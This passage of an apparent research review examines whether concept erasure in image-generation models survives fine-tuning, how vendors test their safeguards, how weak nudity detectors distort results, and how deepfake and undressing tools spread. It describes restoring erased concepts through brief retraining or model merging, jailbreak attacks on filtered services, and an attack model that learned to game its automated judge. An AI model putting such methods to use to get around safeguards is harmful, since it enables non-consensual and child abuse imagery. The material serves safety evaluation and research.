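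The proof explains why ordinary training overwrites an edit, but not why a particular actor's face comes back. In this simple model, "erased" means that W predicts no noise along certain directions, and fine-tuning makes it predict noise there again. That isn't enough to draw the concept, because if the new pictures contain nothing along one of those directions, the best prediction treats everything there as noise, and the sampler removes it.

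The fine-tuning pictures didn't show the erased celebrities, so the likenesses that came back can only have come from the edited model's weights. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues had already concluded that models edited with ESD and UCE still contain the erased concepts. Accidental revival is strong evidence for this, perhaps stronger than the results of most of their probes.

### Deliberate relearning

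Someone who wants a concept back has no reason to train on other things. *Erased or Dormant?* tested what happens when the training aims at the concept itself. Its first version, from May 2025, used ESD and UCE to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time, and then retrained the edited models briefly in two ways. One used example pictures of the object. The other reversed ESD's objective, so that training pushed the noise prediction towards the concept. A classifier gave these average recognition rates:

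| Stage | Erased with ESD | Erased with UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| Retrained on example pictures | 47.0% | 58.3% |
| Retrained with ESD's objective reversed | 76.7% | 48.8% |

UCE had resisted accidental revival of erased concepts well, but it did not withstand this retraining. Its score for chain saws rose from 0% to 98.5%, above the unedited model's 77.3%. Each timed retraining run took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

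Recovery was uneven. After UCE, golf balls still appeared in 68.5% of images, and retraining on pictures of golf balls reduced this to 15.0%. The results for artists' styles, measured by CLIP similarity between a picture and a description of the style, are hard to use. Caravaggio scored 0.226 with the unedited model and 0.971 after retraining. A picture and a text almost never score that high in CLIP, so the two numbers probably don't measure the same thing.

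A later version extended the work to six erasure methods and proposed that recovery is quick because erasure leaves the weights close to their original values. If erasure changes the weights from θ to θ + Δ, subtracting Δ restores them exactly, so when Δ is small, a small change is enough to undo the erasure. Developers keep Δ small on purpose because large changes damage the model's ability to draw other things.

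Closeness alone doesn't make recovery easy, because the person retraining also has to find the right direction. A model has hundreds of millions of weights, and a random change the same size as Δ would almost certainly not bring back a church. Example pictures provide the direction, since each one shows which predictions are wrong and how to correct them. Where the original model is public, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4, anyone can use its weights instead of searching.

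Relearning a concept from examples doesn't show that it was still in the model, because fine-tuning can also add concepts a model never had, as Creţu and colleagues had done with 200 pictures of the Pokémon Sprigatito. To show that the concept was dormant, researchers would have to fine-tune a second model that never learned it and compare how quickly the two models learn it. *Erased or Dormant?* doesn't make that comparison. According to the paper's formula, the training target in its reversed-ESD test comes from the unedited model, so part of what returned may have been copied from there.

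Whether a model retained an erased concept or relearned it during fine-tuning matters less for safety than for understanding erasure. If a few minutes of training are enough to restore the concept, the model can generate the prohibited images in either case.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

AdvUnlearn and STEREO search for prompts that bring a concept back and train the model against them. Developers can treat fine-tuning the same way: simulate it during the erasure, look at the model that would result, and adjust the starting weights so that this model is harmless too. In outline, the aim is to minimise

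harm(θ) + harm(θ after simulated fine-tuning) + damage to other concepts

The second term is the difficult one because it depends on θ through a whole training run. The developer needs to know how a small change at the start of the run would alter the result.

In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to make fine-tuning on an erased concept damage the model as well. They observed that a model with nudity erased still retains harmless related concepts, such as "skin", which make nudity easier to relearn. Their method adds a training objective to an existing erasure method. The resulting model is meant to behave like any other erased model in ordinary use. If someone fine-tunes it on nudity, the related concepts are meant to "self-destruct", making nudity harder to relearn. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL.

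This idea is ingenious because it uses the attacker's own training against them. But a person who can teach a model nudity can presumably teach it skin as well, with more pictures and a longer run. The trap could also harm legitimate users such as medical illustrators or swimwear retailers, who might set it off by training on pictures similar enough to nudity, leaving their model unable to draw people properly.

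ResAlign, proposed in 2025, uses a shortcut for the difficult term. It treats fine-tuning as a search for weights θ′ that do well on the new data without moving far from θ:

θ′ = the weights that minimise [fine-tuning error(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2c]

The number c sets how far fine-tuning may go, and the smallest value of the expression in brackets is called a Moreau envelope. For example, if a model has a single weight w, the fine-tuning error is (w′ − 1)², and c is 0.5, the minimum lies halfway between the starting weight and 1. A model that starts at 0 therefore ends at 0.5, and moving the start by 0.1 moves the end by 0.05. ResAlign can calculate directly how the starting weights affect the final ones, without retracing every update of a simulated run. It also trains across many simulated fine-tuning set-ups, which is intended to make the protection carry over to others.

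Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, object that ResAlign still depends on which fine-tuning set-ups the developer simulates and may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Their comparison gives this worry some support. They erased guns from the models and then fine-tuned them. The attack success rate against ResAlign stayed at 4% after fine-tuning with LoRA, but rose to 14% with BOFT and 12% with LoHa, two other fine-tuning techniques.

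### SHACE

*Erased but Recoverable* proposes Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure (SHACE), a method that chooses which attention heads to edit. Each attention layer has several heads, which run the same calculation in parallel, each with its own slice of the query, key and value matrices. Fine-tuning changes some heads a lot and others hardly at all. SHACE finds the heads that barely change and leaves them unedited.

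To find them, the team fine-tuned the original model on subjects unrelated to the erased concept and compared each head's output before and after. They used LoRA and two other common techniques: DreamBooth, which ties a new word to a handful of pictures of, say, someone's dog, and Custom Diffusion, which changes only a small part of the model. For each head, they calculated

similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r

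change in size = |log(m / m₀)|

U₀ and U contain the r main directions of the head's output before and after fine-tuning, and m₀ and m are the output's average lengths before and after. Suppose a head has one main direction, which turns from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). The similarity is 0.8², or 0.64, where 1 would mean no change. If the output also shrinks to half its length, the change in size is 0.69, the same as if the length had doubled. A head ranks high if its similarity stays high and its output size stays steady across all the fine-tuning runs.

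SHACE then erases the concept with an objective much like ESD's, but freezes the parts of the matrices belonging to the 30 most stable cross-attention heads. It also uses a set of pictures of the concept and a blend of several prompts, so that the erasure covers more than one word.

Li, Xiong and colleagues argue that fine-tuning tends to return stable heads, the ones it otherwise leaves alone, to their original behaviour, which undoes the erasure. We might expect the opposite, that an edit stored in these heads would last. As evidence, they fine-tuned models that other methods had edited and found that the stable heads' outputs were then closer to the unedited model's than those of other heads. But this doesn't show that the stable heads moved back, because the erasure may have changed them less to begin with.

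In the main test, each model had the concept of guns erased and was then fine-tuned on four pictures of a dog. The first two columns below give the paper's basic attack success rate after three kinds of fine-tuning. The other columns give the results of two attacks that search for prompts, before and after DreamBooth.

| Method | Before → after DreamBooth | After LoRA / Custom Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Prompting4Debugging |
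|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 24% | 6% / 10% | 20% → 51% | 47% → 24% |
| UCE | 8% → 10% | 10% / 14% | 36% → 48% | 8% → 14% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% → 30% | 32% / 28% | 64% → 70% | 26% → 10% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% → 14% | 14% / 10% | 10% → 48% | 15% → 16% |
| ResAlign | 4% → 8% | 4% / 8% | 36% → 56% | 20% → 22% |
| SHACE | 0% → 6% | 2% / 2% | 10% → 16% | 2% → 8% |

Fine-tuning on four images of a dog raised ESD's rate twelvefold. Co-Erasing, which trains on images as well as text, was initially as strong as SHACE but weakened much more under DreamBooth. SHACE's rates stayed low throughout, and its basic rate was 4% with both BOFT and LoHa. It was also 4% when the fine-tuning images showed a person or a vase instead of a dog. SHACE's image quality was similar to that of the other methods, so poor image quality doesn't explain its low rates.

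Several attack success rates fell after fine-tuning. Prompting4Debugging's success rate against ESD fell from 47% to between 24% and 32% after every kind of fine-tuning, even as the basic rate rose. Its rate against Forget-Me-Not fell from 26% to 10% with DreamBooth. UnlearnDiffAtk's rate against ResAlign fell from 36% to 22% when the new pictures showed a person. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to unusual text, which may break some attack prompts while ordinary requests start working again. Some of the decreases may also be due to chance. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts per test, so a difference of four points would be only two images.

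Judged only by how little the rates rose after fine-tuning, SHACE's lead is smaller than it looks in the table. Under DreamBooth, UCE's basic rate rose by 2 points, ResAlign's by 4 and SHACE's by 6. SHACE still has the lowest final rate in that column, mainly because it started at zero. With UnlearnDiffAtk, SHACE and Forget-Me-Not tie for the smallest rise, at 6 points, but SHACE started at 10% and Forget-Me-Not at 64%.

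The most informative part of the paper is a comparison of SHACE with versions that protect different heads:

| Protected heads | Basic rate | UnlearnDiffAtk | Prompting4Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% | 6% → 34% |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| 20 most stable | 4% → 4% | 14% → 18% | 10% → 10% |
| 50 most stable | 6% → 6% | 20% → 22% | 12% → 12% |
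| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% | 2% → 8% |
| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% | 0% → 10% |

Without protected heads, the erasure worked very well at first but failed after fine-tuning on four dog pictures. Protecting some heads made it much more durable, though the choice of heads mattered surprisingly little. After fine-tuning, the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk rose by 6 points with the most stable heads protected, 8 with random heads and 10 with the least stable. On the basic rate, random heads and the least stable heads did as well as SHACE or slightly better. The main advantage of the stable heads appeared before any fine-tuning, when UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 34% and 28% for the other two choices.

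So the experiment is good evidence for freezing part of the cross-attention layers during erasure, but much weaker evidence that the stable heads are special. The fine-tuning was also mild, because dogs have little to do with guns, whereas Suriyakumar's team trained on celebrities after erasing celebrities. A tougher test of SHACE would erase guns and fine-tune on other weapons, or erase nudity and fine-tune on swimwear.

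### What a higher cost of relearning could achieve

Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE, like other methods that edit a model's weights, lacks "general guarantees against explicit relearning". It's hard to see how any such method could offer them, because fine-tuning reduces a model's error on whatever pictures it receives, whether they show guns or dogs. An open model is useful partly because its owners can teach it new things from a few examples. *Erased or Dormant?* calls the conflict between this flexibility and lasting erasure the "personalization–erasure paradox".

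Anyone retraining a model also has the advantage of choosing the images, method and length of training after the developer has finalised the weights and released them. A defence that holds for 600 updates, the longest run in SHACE's tests, may fail after 6,000. Someone could even overwrite every weight and train the network from scratch, so no released weights can rule out relearning, and developers can only hope to make it harder.

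A sensible test of erasure is to compare how many pictures the edited model needs to relearn a concept with how many a model never trained on it needs to learn it. If the edited model relearns guns from far fewer pictures, some of the concept remained after erasure, but if it needs as many, the erasure has done about all that removal can do. Unfortunately, a model needs few pictures to learn a single new concept, as the Sprigatito example showed. Methods like meta-unlearning are interesting because they try to make relearning harder than learning from scratch.

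Papers should therefore report how many training images and how much computing time an edited model needs to produce the erased concept at a given rate, and how much a model that never learned the concept needs to reach the same rate. *Erased or Dormant?* partly does this with its seven-minute figure, but that figure is for cassette players, which a classifier recognised in only 6.75% of the unedited model's images.

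Making erased concepts even moderately harder to restore would help in some settings. It would protect hobbyists and businesses that fine-tune a model for their own purposes and don't want it to start drawing nudes. It would also help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers without giving them the weights. Such a company can screen the training pictures, limit the length of training and test the result before anyone uses it, so the erasure only has to survive the training the company allows.

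When a model's weights are open, making erased concepts harder to restore would mostly discourage people with little skill or patience. Images of nudity are plentiful, so an erasure method that forced people to fine-tune on thousands of them instead of dozens would not be much of an obstacle. Only one person has to do the fine-tuning, because they can share the result with everyone else as a small LoRA file.

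## 2025 to 2026: tests of developers' own safety measures

Most of the experiments so far used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Companies now tune newer, more capable image models before releasing them, usually without publishing their methods. In 2026, Black Forest Labs and OpenAI published results from tests of their own safeguards. Black Forest Labs tested models that anyone can download, while OpenAI tested a hosted service with filters around the model, so their figures aren't comparable.

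### FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) introduced a family of models in November. Some are available only as hosted services. FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion parameters, has open weights, and four smaller open models called FLUX.2 [klein] followed. All the FLUX.2 models can edit uploaded pictures as well as create new ones.

In February 2026, Black Forest Labs explained how it had tried to make the five open models safe. It filtered pornography and known CSAM out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. The fine-tuning covered written requests and uploaded pictures. The company doesn't describe its training examples or training loss, so outsiders can't tell whether the method resembles ESD, AlignGuard or neither.

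Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, attack the models with about 3,800 prompts aimed at producing NCII and CSAM. Some prompts were direct requests, while others were disguised or were meant to build a prohibited picture from features that were harmless on their own. In tests with an uploaded picture, the request might be to undress the person in it or make them look younger.

Human labellers judged the results. For NCII, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. For CSAM, they considered apparent age along with any nudity or suggestive content. This test is more relevant to these two risks than counting body parts on I2P prompts.

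The fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Black Forest Labs also reports that its released models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The [klein] models, which the company expects to be the most widely run on people's own computers, had the fewest.

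These are large reductions, but the fine-tuning started from models trained on little pornography. It had less to suppress than it would have had in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and it might work much less well on a model trained on unfiltered data. However, the 77% to 98% reductions don't include whatever the filtering had already achieved.

Black Forest Labs gives each model's failure rate only relative to that of the worst model in the test, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If Hunyuan failed on half of the prompts, a model with a tenth of its failure rate would fail on about 190 out of 3,800. If Hunyuan failed on 5%, that model would fail on only 19. A developer deciding whether to use FLUX.2 would need to know the absolute failure rate.

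The comparison probably also favours FLUX.2. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions, and Black Forest Labs used the results to refine the tuning. The other companies had no chance to prepare for Cinder's attacks in this way. A fairer comparison would use new kinds of attack that none of the developers had seen. Cinder also gave some competing models only the text tests or only the image tests, because those models couldn't do both.

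The evaluation's biggest gap is that it didn't measure resistance to fine-tuning, which had restored erased concepts in most academic tests. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power an attacker needs. That is plausible, since there is less to recover from a model trained on little pornography. But the company hasn't published measurements of how much harder its safeguards make relearning, and it relies partly on hosting platforms to take down abusive LoRAs.

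According to Black Forest Labs, further tests with Cinder suggested that standard moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining failures. This helps only where someone runs the moderation, and two of the [klein] models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require users to run a filter.

### OpenAI's image service

People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), which announced the new version on 8 September. These users have prompt-only access, so OpenAI can put several checks between them and the image model:

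1. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules.
2. A separate safety model, trained to reason about content policies, checks the text and any uploaded pictures.
3. If the image model generates a picture, the safety model checks it before the user sees it.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports how the system handled prompts written to produce prohibited images. The results below are for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two image models in the release.

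| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Of the sexual prompts, 0.52% produced an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The percentages in that row fit one failure in 193 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, so 0.52% is an imprecise estimate. The previous version's rate was 2.07%, or four failures in 193, and OpenAI's statistical test found no significant difference between the two versions.

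These figures measure the whole system. OpenAI calls the middle column "Unsafe Generation Blocked", but it includes prompts that the first check refused before the image model received them. The table therefore doesn't show what the image model would have drawn.

One service's model might draw 90 nudes in response to 100 requests for them, with filters stopping 89. Another service's model might draw only two in response to the same number of requests, with filters stopping one. Users of both services would see one nude picture, but the first model would be far more dangerous if someone stole the weights and ran it without filters. The 0.52% figure doesn't show which of these services OpenAI's resembles.

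OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, is more informative. OpenAI let the system generate pictures from adversarial prompts, then measured which ones its checks would have caught. An automated grader decided whether each picture broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI ran the test in the ordinary "instant" mode and in a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before making a picture.

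| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In instant mode, more than a fifth of the pictures broke the rules, so the model still had some unsafe capabilities. The filters were mainly responsible for keeping those pictures from users. The test covered all of OpenAI's prohibited categories, though, and the card doesn't give a separate figure for nudity.

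Thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited pictures because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The final failure rate was almost the same, though, because the filters caught a smaller share of the prohibited pictures that remained. Perhaps the training mainly removed the obvious cases, which filters also catch easily. The image model's own weights may be no safer, since thinking mode can change a request before the picture is made.

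The two checks complement each other well. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 prohibited pictures, and the prompt check caught 60 of them (69%). This is not far below the 77.2% it caught overall, so the two checks mostly failed on different pictures.

All these results depend on an automated grader, and if it misses the same kinds of unsafe pictures as the filters, some unsafe pictures will count as safe. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may contain errors, that its findings apply only to a fixed set of prompts, and that the rates don't reflect ordinary use. The 0.52% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the 3 billion pictures a week are unsafe, but at that volume even one unsafe picture in a million would mean 3,000 a week.

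An outside experiment shows that a filter's effectiveness depends heavily on its strictness. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) ran FLUX.2 [klein] 9B behind OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores each picture for sexual content. Two automatic attacks trained against a permissive filter, with a threshold of 0.85, got nudity past it in 8.3% and 13.0% of pictures. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.05 without changing the image model, both rates fell to 0%. This supports Black Forest Labs' claim about moderation, although a stronger attack still occasionally got through the strict filter. Such a low threshold probably also blocks many harmless pictures.

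### Checking the judges against people

Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested the programs that researchers use to decide whether an attack has worked. They collected about 1,300 pictures, mostly from commercial systems, and labelled each as explicit, borderline, or at most a weak violation. Only explicit pictures counted as successful attacks. They compared these labels with the results from NudeNet and several other such programs.

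Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Recall is the share of truly explicit pictures that the judge finds, and precision is the share of the pictures it flags that are truly explicit. A judge with low recall makes a model look safer than it is, while one with low precision can make it look more dangerous. These were NudeNet's results on nudity:

| System | Explicit pictures, according to people | Found by NudeNet | Recall | Precision |
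|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 22 of 87 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 53 of 189 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Nano Banana Pro 1 (Google) | 26 of 164 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 21 of 64 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 | 75 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

On the first four systems, NudeNet found only 13 of the 122 explicit pictures. It did much better on Leonardo.ai, which has weaker safeguards. A likely reason is that the stricter services had already blocked the obvious nudes, leaving pictures that are hard for any detector to recognise. If so, NudeNet's recall of 0.05 to 0.24 applies to pictures that got past a company's filters, and we can't assume it misses as many in unfiltered pictures from Stable Diffusion.

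Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general AI model that can read images, did better when the researchers gave it detailed written criteria, with recall of 0.70 to 0.91 on the same four systems. But its precision was 0.51 to 0.68, so about a third to a half of the pictures it flagged weren't explicit by the human standard. The researchers therefore had people check the main results.

The human labels have weaknesses too. The annotators belonged to the research team, and some of the samples contained only about 20 explicit pictures. The team also used Gemini's scores to choose much of its main nudity sample and included extra pictures that Gemini rated highly, which probably makes Gemini's recall look better than it is. The annotators often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and only 0.24 for hateful pictures,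 so no judge could match all of them perfectly.

### Attacks that mostly stopped working

Weak judges can also make attacks look much more successful than they are. Kharlapenko's team reran RPG-RT, which trains a language model to write attack prompts, using NudeNet to supply the reward. By NudeNet's count, the attack succeeded on DALL·E 3 with 17 of 33 prompts. Gemini rated the pictures from only 3 of the same run's 990 attempts as sufficiently explicit, so at most 3 of the 33 prompts had worked. The language model had mostly learned to write prompts for pictures that NudeNet wrongly counted as successes.

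The paper's version of FGPI, another attack that trains a prompt writer, also scored lower when Gemini was the judge. In a test on a local model, its success rate fell from 73.3% of prompts with the original kind of judge to 6.7% with Gemini. Using Gemini for the reward as well made the attacks somewhat stronger, but RPG-RT still succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts on DALL·E 3.

Three other attacks, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, succeeded 92% to 100% of the time when the team reproduced the original experiments on open models. On DALL·E 3, a commercial service with several layers of protection, all three scored 0%. They did so even with the judges that the attacks' developers had used, so the choice of judge doesn't explain these failures.

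The original reports about DALL·E 3 may still have been right at the time, since OpenAI may have blocked the successful prompts afterwards. Kharlapenko and colleagues also had to rebuild some attacks from published descriptions, and they acknowledge that their versions may be weaker.

Their own attack did better, producing human-confirmed nudity with up to 13% of prompts on current services from OpenAI and Google.

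### What weak judges mean for erasure scores

Many of the erasure results for Stable Diffusion also depend on NudeNet to detect nudity. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, tested it on 8,000 images from the original model, half of them generated from prompts for nudity. Its precision was 99.6%, but its recall was only 56.9%. Q16, the broader classifier used in many I2P tests, detected 5.8% of the nude images.

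Most of the pictures that NudeNet missed probably did show nudity. Some of the prompts for nudity may have produced clothed people, which would make NudeNet's recall look too low. But Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained their own classifier on similar pictures, and it found 99.0% of the supposed nudes, which would be unlikely if many of them looked like ordinary pictures. The result also suggests that researchers could build a much better nudity detector for Stable Diffusion's pictures without much difficulty.

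Low recall alone doesn't invalidate a comparison between two models. For any judge,

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

where the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pictures that the judge flags. Suppose a model draws nudes in 80% of pictures, and erasure reduces this to 20%, a true reduction of 75%. With a recall of 0.57 and no false alarms, the measured rates are 45.6% and 11.4%. Both are too low, but the reduction is still 75%.

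The apparent reduction can mislead if erasure changes the kinds of pictures the judge classifies. If the remaining nudes are unusual and recall on them drops to 0.20, the measured rate after erasure is 4% and the apparent reduction is 91%. If recall stays the same, but the edited model draws blurred or partly covered bodies and the judge wrongly flags 10% of its harmless pictures, the measured rate is 19.4% and the apparent reduction is only 57%.

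There is good evidence that NudeNet raises false alarms. Xiang and colleagues, for example, saw it flag puppets and suits of armour as nudity. The problem can appear before erasure too. *TEA* (2026), which describes a method that edits text encoders, reports that NudeNet flagged 67.90% of FLUX.1 [dev]'s pictures on one set of attack prompts, while the safety model LlavaGuard rated only 11.50% of the same pictures unsafe. The method's remaining failure rate also looked much lower with LlavaGuard, at well below 1% on two sets of prompts.

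Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers use NudeNet. The detector scores each body part, and researchers choose the minimum score and which parts to count. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts exposed body parts that score above 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) sets the minimum at 0.6 and includes feet, armpits and bellies. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets the minimum at 0.8 to reduce false alarms.

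These choices can change a result more than many erasure methods do. With a minimum of 0.75 and six kinds of body part, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) counted 209 detections from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the I2P prompts. Earlier tests of the same model on the same prompts counted 646 and 743. The totals still differ when only female breasts, genitals and buttocks are counted, at 198, 258 and 320. Detection counts from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the papers used the same settings.

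Rankings within a single paper seem more reliable, at least when the differences are large. *CGCE* (2025) re-evaluated several erasure methods with GPT-4o mini, and the paper's own method still had the lowest rate of unsafe pictures on four of five prompt sets. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five people labelled 2,000 pictures from each of ten models, and the results agreed with the automatic evaluation. Both teams had a method to promote, but the judges, including the human ones, are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

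Methods such as MACE and RECE therefore probably do reduce nudity a great deal on ordinary prompts. Reported rates of a few percent or less deserve the most doubt, because a handful of missed pictures could mean that the true rate is twice as high. It isn't clear how often NudeNet misses nudity in pictures from the edited models, because Liu, Zhou and colleagues measured its recall on the original Stable Diffusion, and Kharlapenko's team measured it on commercial systems. To find out, researchers would need people to label a random sample of pictures from the edited models, including ones that NudeNet had marked as safe.

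## 2022 to 2026: modified copies of open-weight models

Developers test the model they release, but many people run a copy that someone else has changed. A released model is a set of ordinary files. Its developer can delete the download page but cannot remove the copies on other people's computers, and anyone with a copy can upload it again.

Anyone who dislikes the restrictions in a safer release can therefore keep using a model from 2022, along with the LoRAs that hobbyists have since made for it.

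Users also merge models. In the simplest kind of merge, a program averages two models weight by weight:

merged weight = (1 − m) × weight in model A + m × weight in model B

With m at 0.5, weights of 0.20 and 0.40 merge to 0.30. The merged model usually works only if both models descend from the same base model, because their weights are then still similar. Suppose model A has a safety edit and model B doesn't. An equal merge halves every change that the edit made, even if the person merging them only wanted B's drawing style. The merged file doesn't have to list the models it came from, so the next user may not know that one of them had a safety edit.

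LoRAs are tied more closely to their base model. A LoRA made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't work on FLUX, because the two models' weight matrices have different sizes. But it usually works on other models fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Users can also load several LoRAs at once.

### Deepfake models on sharing sites

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a peer-reviewed study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), has the best count of models made to imitate real people. It found 34,439 variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded these variants 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. About 80% were LoRAs. Some variants imitated people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many uploaders used as few as 20 photographs, and the training time advertised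 in one tutorial was 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

This is a count of deepfake models, and nobody knows how many of them were used to make NCII. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the variants "sexy", but fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai's rules prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a good reason not to advertise that use. The count also excludes models that people kept to themselves or shared privately.

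Hawkins and colleagues then labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of Stable Diffusion and FLUX by hand, using their names and descriptions. These came from both Civitai and Hugging Face:

| Base model | Variants labelled | Deepfake | Sexual, judging by name | Downloads of deepfake variants on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) | 411 (4%) | 759,049 |
| FLUX | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 208 (5%) | 721,705 |

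About 96% of the deepfake variants imitated women. Black Forest Labs released the first FLUX models in August 2024, and the data end that December. In those five months, deepfake variants of FLUX got almost as many downloads as those of Stable Diffusion had in more than two years. Uploads of "Celebrity" models also jumped in August 2024 and reached nearly 2,400 in December. The timing alone doesn't prove that FLUX caused the increase, but the timing and the labelled sample together are strong evidence that it did.

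### Image-editing apps on Hugging Face

People can use a modified model without downloading anything. Hugging Face hosts small apps called Spaces, which let visitors run models in a web browser for free. Visitors to a Space have prompt-only access, even if the model behind it has open weights.

In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics published an audit of these apps, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). The researchers tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and an undisguised six-word request to undress her. Seven of the nine models complied.

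Bouchaud and Semenzin also had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users sent. Most of those that checked used Stable Diffusion's output filter from 2022, which had missed about half of the explicit images in one of Rando and colleagues' tests. Reading the code can't reveal safeguards inside a model or on an outside service that the Space calls, so more than 3% of the Spaces may have safeguards, but the seven models that complied had no effective safeguard.

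To find out what visitors ask for, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests for a week. The Spaces showed every visitor an error message and never produced a picture. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A model that reads images and text labelled 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

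Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual use, but it may not be one. Someone who gets an error may reword the request and try again, and each new wording counts separately. People whose requests ChatGPT has refused may also be more likely to try an obscure Space. It's unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. The figures are good evidence of heavy demand for this kind of abuse, but they don't measure what share of Hugging Face's visitors want it.

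The audit is weak evidence about whether safety tuning works, because the report doesn't establish whether any of the nine models had been safety-tuned. The seven that complied might have had tuning that failed, no tuning at all, or tuning that someone had undone. Any of these is plausible, since Black Forest Labs' own tests found large differences between open models on such requests. Researchers could find out by sending the same request to the developer's original model and to the copy in the Space.

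Image editing also differs from the task in most erasure research, which is generating images from text. An uploaded photograph supplies the person's likeness, so the model doesn't need to have learned their name or face. A low nudity count on the I2P text prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model won't undress someone in a photograph.

Two days after the audit came out, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. She asked how the company reviewed Spaces, how many it had removed and what it would change, and requested answers by 20 August. According to the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged to WIRED a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of editing tools and said it was working on the problem, but that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't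 technically possible.

That may be true of a universal filter, because the platform has 1.5 million Spaces running all kinds of code, but it's a poor reason not to check the most popular image editors. On 5 August, AI Forensics used its project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) to announce a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make NCII. Hugging Face could run a similar test on an app before promoting it in search results.

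### The count of AI-made abuse images

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 6,310 AI-made images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 identified in all of 2025. The monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025.

InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) explains that the new figures cover only still images. News reports also give a larger total for 2025, the 8,029 items in the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), but that total includes videos. Comparing it with the 6,310 images would falsely suggest that the problem was growing slowly.

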